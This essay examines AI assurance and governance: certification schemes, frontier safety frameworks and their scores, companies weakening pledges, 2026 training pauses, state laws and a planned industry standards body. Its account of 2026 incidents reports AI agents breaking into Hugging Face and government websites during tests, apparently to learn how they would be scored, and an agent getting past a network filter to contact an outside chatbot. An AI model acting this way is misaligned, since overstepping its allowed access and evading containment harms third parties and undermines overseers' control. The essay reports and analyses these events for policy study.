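BSI announced new schemes on 14 October 2026 that examine AI products more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. One tests finished applications, such as chatbots, for correct answers, factual consistency and toxic language. Another assesses how a company manages the risks of a particular product. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* notes that these services are not interchangeable with one another or with the assessments the AI Act requires. A customer can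 learn more about a chatbot from a good test result than from a management certificate, but the result applies only to the version and the questions tested.

Repeated product tests could also help show whether ISO/IEC 42001 itself works. Researchers could test a company's chatbot before certification and again a year later, but they would need to compare the results with those from similar uncertified companies, because AI products improve quickly whether or not their makers are certified. Companies on a certifier's waiting list would suit this comparison well, since they have also chosen to apply, which removes much of the self-selection.

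Companies' internal decisions would be even more informative than test scores. Researchers could record how often a failed safety test delays a release, or how long a company takes to fix a serious fault. Suppose 30% of failed tests delay a release at companies on the waiting list, compared with 45% at certified ones. Under the usual statistical conventions, a study would need about 160 failed tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if most of the tests came from a few companies. Researchers would need the companies' cooperation to collect these records, and the companies that agree may be the ones with the least to hide.

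Recent work doesn't show whether AI audits and certificates change practice. Gerchick and colleagues analysed published audits, which can't show whether employers treated applicants differently afterwards. CEPA makes a good case that customers value ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but customers also valued ISO 14001 certificates, including those held by facilities that had done little to earn them.

Certification bodies could publish figures they already hold on how many applicants fail, how often they suspend certificates and how many serious nonconformities auditors find. These figures would roughly show how hard it is for a minimal system to pass, although companies that expect to fail may never apply.

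## Safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sets many of its own targets, but ISO wrote the requirements that auditors check. For the worst things an advanced AI model might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the companies that build the models have written the requirements as well as the targets. Each company publishes them in a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with a framework, more than twice as many as at the start of that year.

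At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many companies promised to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 that had done so and six, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, that had not.

### From a capability to a decision

Suppose a company worries that its next model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Under a typical framework, it would work through four steps:

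1. **Threshold.** Before the model exists, the company writes down the level of ability that would worry it, for example that the model helps someone with basic training much more than a web search would.
2. **Evaluation.** It tests the model, trying to bring out everything the model can do, because a determined attacker will do the same.
3. **Safeguard.** If the model crosses the threshold, or the company can't rule that out, it adds protections. These might include filters on the model's answers and tighter security around its weights, so that nobody can steal a copy.
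4. **Decision.** Senior staff review the evidence and decide whether to release the model, restrict it or stop work on it.

Some thresholds are fairly precise. OpenAI has one for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Most thresholds are looser and use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

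Companies also differ in who decides. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can make decisions without the group. A committee of the board can reverse their decisions.

Companies do use their safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. The frameworks are meant to make companies do this extra work even when test results are inconclusive.

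It is harder to tell whether the safeguards were good enough. Bengio and colleagues also report that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past models' safeguards about half the time. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 6.7%

A company could therefore promise to stop 93% of attacks, and half of the people who try ten times would still succeed at least once. A useful limit has to specify how many attempts it covers. According to Stelling and colleagues, no company had set a measurable limit of this kind.

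### Twelve frameworks against ordinary risk management

Stelling and colleagues of the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100% and gave the four parts of risk management equal weight in the total. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision from the 12 frameworks for each criterion.

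| Part of risk management | What the criteria ask for | Median | Highest company | Best provisions combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, and an account of how each could cause harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | A maximum acceptable risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Safeguards chosen in advance, then tested and monitored | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
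| Governing | Named risk owners, independent challenge, audit and board oversight | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The frameworks differ most from a conventional safety standard in how they treat acceptable risk. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 start from a maximum rate of dangerous failures. None of the 12 companies states both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it may become before the company must act. xAI aims to prevent certain kinds of misuse from causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but its framework gives no probability. The yearly chance of such harm could be one in a hundred or one in a million and still fit that description.

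This may partly reflect the state of the science, since nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance that a chatbot contributes to an attack, and Bengio and colleagues also found no clear method for setting acceptable levels of risk. That doesn't excuse weak governance, because banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

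Almost no company described how it would look for kinds of danger it had not already listed. Measures against a model escaping human control were also weak, with a median score of 6%. Companies mostly described research they intended to do.

The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with careful staff and a short document will score badly. A company can also score well and then not follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results its framework had promised. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Two other assessments rank Google DeepMind above Meta. This one puts Meta slightly ahead because it counts only commitments in the framework.

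The 54% in the bottom row is probably an optimistic target, because it combines the best of 12 documents, including those of companies with less capable models. A company that never expects to build a dangerous model can promise an annual external audit more easily than a company that expects to build one next year.

### Did companies keep earlier promises?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models, protect their weights and label AI-generated images. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question where they found enough evidence that it had kept its promise. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed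 on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30, and Apple, which signed a year after the first signatories, scored lowest, with four. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' alliance, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. Membership may have helped, but the companies that joined also had the largest safety teams and the most public attention.

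Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score on this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be closer, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five all fell short of full marks. Those five could have earned at most two of three points each, or ten of the 48 available to all companies (20.8%).

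The companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and audio, averaging 92%, but half of them made no models that produce either. Those companies got all four points because they had nothing to label, which added 13 percentage points to their totals. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

A company could miss a point without having broken a promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they did, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The Cornell researchers had the same difficulty with New York's hiring audits. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but companies might have done this anyway because it is good advertising.

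Scores also depended on how generously Wang and colleagues read vague promises. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the commitment didn't define what would be sufficient.

### What companies did when a rule became expensive

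A promise to pause doesn't require a company to give anything up until it has a model it wants to release. Several companies have weakened their frameworks as their models improved.

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests were above the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published in August, did not contain them. A draft binds nobody, so xAI broke no rule, but the thresholds disappeared just when they would have mattered. The final version also changed several promises from "would" to "may".

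Google DeepMind revised its framework in 2025 too. The old version had a threshold for AI that sped up AI research progress, for example to twice its 2020 to 2024 pace. The new one refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress. It also allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk from models competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public document while keeping stricter rules internally.

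Anthropic made the most prominent change. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it pledged to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and *Semafor* and *Transformer* reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic published a long explanation. The change was less sudden than it looked, because the previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor released something equally dangerous without them.

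Anthropic's case depends on what competitors do when a careful company stops. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful company adds a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe and its careless rival adds 2%. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from about 3% to 2%. But if the rival takes the careful company's customers and money, speeds up, and raises its own risk to 3%, the total stays at about 3%. Nobody knows which outcome is more realistic, and a company that wants to keep selling has a motive to believe that pausing wouldn't help.

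Under the earlier test for bypass, Anthropic did not bypass its pledge, because it withdrew the pledge before breaking it. OpenAI similarly withdrew its promise that ChatGPT's page fetcher would obey robots.txt. For anyone who relied on such a promise, withdrawing it may differ little from breaking it.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times in 2026, at considerable cost. The dates below come from its own reports, including *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and press coverage. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's flagship model, and "Critical" is the highest danger level in the company's framework.

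| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and pauses internal work that lacks stronger controls |
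| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned run stays on hold until 28 August |
| 1 September | OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing Astra, without its most advanced cyber abilities |
| 20 September | An agent in training gets past a network filter and contacts an outside chatbot |
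| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses most other work in which its most capable models use tools |
| 28 September | Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

The Press Trust of India linked the September pause to the agent that got past the filter, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

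OpenAI's framework, bad publicity and pressure from officials could each have led to these decisions, but the framework best explains how OpenAI handled Astra in August and September. OpenAI classified the model under the framework and restricted the abilities that led to that classification. Stelling and colleagues quote a commitment to "halt further development" at the Critical level, but OpenAI released Astra two days after classifying it as Critical. The release was not necessarily a violation, because the framework lets work resume once OpenAI has specified safeguards that OpenAI itself considers strong enough.

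GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a product because of its own tests, in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This was a problem with the model's behaviour, whereas most thresholds in these frameworks concern what a model can do. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution by then, since a senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies.

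Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause when it disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In August it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. So a company can pause without a written promise, which makes it harder to credit OpenAI's pauses to its framework. Two companies are too few to settle whether the frameworks lead to pauses. The frameworks may also have helped indirectly, because both companies already had staff and tests for detecting dangerous behaviour.

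### When the test itself is dangerous

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

Frontier safety frameworks are poorly suited to preventing accidents during testing. In most of them, a company tests a model first and then chooses safeguards based on the result. That order makes sense if the danger comes from criminals who use the model after release, or from thieves who steal its weights. It works less well if the model can do harm while being tested, because the company needs the test result to know how tightly to contain the model, but must contain it before it can run the test safely. Evaluators add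 to the problem by removing safeguards, which they do for good reason, to find out the worst the model can do.

A company could solve this by assuming that every new model is at least somewhat more dangerous than the last, and isolating it accordingly until tests show otherwise. Biologists handle unknown viruses similarly. Isolating the model would slow the work down, since many tests are realistic only if the model has access to real tools and websites.

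An escape during testing violates a company's rules if they require isolation, but is out of scope under the earlier criterion if they don't cover testing conditions. Outsiders would need the company's internal security rules to tell which happened, because the published frameworks are too general on this point. The similar failures at Anthropic suggest that the weakness was not unique to OpenAI.

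Governments responded to the harm before settling which rule covered it. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, an official review made 18 recommendations, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). One was to consider making it compulsory to report, within a fixed time, misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents.

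### Laws that enforce a company's own document

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. They must also explain important changes when they make them, as Anthropic did and xAI did not. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine is at most 0.2% of a company's annual revenue.

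The state therefore enforces a standard that the company wrote. Suppose one company promises that no more than 1% of attacks on its model will succeed, and another promises "appropriate safeguards". If tests show that 1.4% of attacks succeed against each model, the state can show that the first company broke its promise, but would struggle to show the same of the second. The law could therefore encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

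In February 2026, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, *Fortune* reported. OpenAI had treated the model as a High cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developers. OpenAI denied any violation, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A court could reject OpenAI's interpretation, but OpenAI wrote the framework and can change its wording.

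New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the other main state measures on frontier models. The New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on safety frameworks that developers write and publish, and it requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must also supply a framework, but the code specifies much of its content.

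According to the law firm Piper Alderman, Australia's government announced in November 2026 that companies would have to publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluation, and that a new regulator would enforce standards the government could update. The penalties would be "significant", but the announcement gave no start date and did not define which companies the rules would cover.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a federal bill that Anthropic has drafted. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review each large developer and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come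 from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has yet done damage on that scale, but the draft's test concerns foreseeable risk, so the government could in principle act before such damage happened. The bill would also override some state laws, so it is hard to say whether it would tighten or loosen the rules overall. For example, a developer in California would face outside evaluators but might no longer be accountable to the state.

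### New promises in late 2026

Companies made or prepared several new commitments in the last months of 2026:

| Arrangement | Who is behind it | Main content | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord, 29 September | President Trump and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary |
| Paris call, November | Six governments and ten companies | Some independent testing, early warnings, and shutting down systems that go wrong | Unclear |
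| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December | The Ditchley Foundation, after meetings that King Charles convened | Ten general principles | None |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Not yet set out |

Trump described the White House accord as "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris call.

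The Dumfries House Principles are the most general of the four. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* quotes their requirement that AI be "safe, honest and transparent by design". Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch. The Principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

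Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be specific, suited to the companies that make them, and publicly verifiable. The White House accord is fairly specific, because anyone can find out whether a company has an outside auditor and a board committee. But it matters more what the auditor may examine and whether anyone may read the result. It would be difficult to show whether a company had kept or broken the Dumfries House Principles.

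### A regulator run by the companies

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). As of early December, no established news outlet appears to have reported a launch.

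Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA depends heavily on the government. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to belong to it, so a firm that FINRA expels loses much of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules.

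The AI companies had first wanted federal oversight of their new authority too, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. Without a law behind it, the authority could expel a company but not stop it from selling its models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that such design choices would determine whether a FINRA-style regulator worked.

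AI companies have advantages in writing safety standards. They can test models months before anyone else has access to them, and they can revise a rule within weeks of an accident, whereas a standards body would need years. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese report on the plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up an AI safety organisation, adds that some members of the working group doubt that the government's own testing centre has the resources to keep up.

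Self-regulation has also worked in at least one dangerous industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reports the results to the companies' chief executives. Each company had a strong reason to care about safety at the others' plants, since another accident anywhere could close the whole industry. But the institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect before the government regulator shut the plant down in 1987, after finding control-room staff asleep on duty.

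AI companies share some of the nuclear operators' incentives, because a disaster at one would bring regulation on all of them. But they compete much more directly. A nuclear utility in the 1980s usually had a local monopoly, so it lost few customers if it spent more on safety, whereas a chatbot's users can switch in a minute.

The main danger of letting companies write the rules is that they might write them to suit themselves, by setting either weak requirements or expensive ones that smaller competitors can't afford. 李 reports that some people in the industry worry about expensive requirements, particularly for developers who give their models away. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to join the first round of evaluations, but standards written without them could apply to them later.

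Companies have captured a safety standard before. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose code many American states adopt as law, voted on whether to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel makers could be liable under antitrust law even though they had followed the association's voting rules.

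Antitrust law can deter capture, but it can also deter cooperation on safety. If three competitors agree to delay their next models by six months, customers have fewer products to choose from, and the law normally forbids such agreements. A safety motive may not make them legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low bids led to unsafe buildings. An agreement on how to test models would probably be legally safer than one on when to release them, so the authority may find testing standards easier to arrange than pauses, even though pauses might matter more.

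Federal supervision would reduce this problem, as it does for FINRA, and would make compulsory membership possible. If Congress doesn't provide it, large customers and insurers could still refuse to deal with companies that hadn't joined the authority. They would first have to agree that membership was worth requiring, which depends on whether the authority ever publishes a finding against one of its founders.
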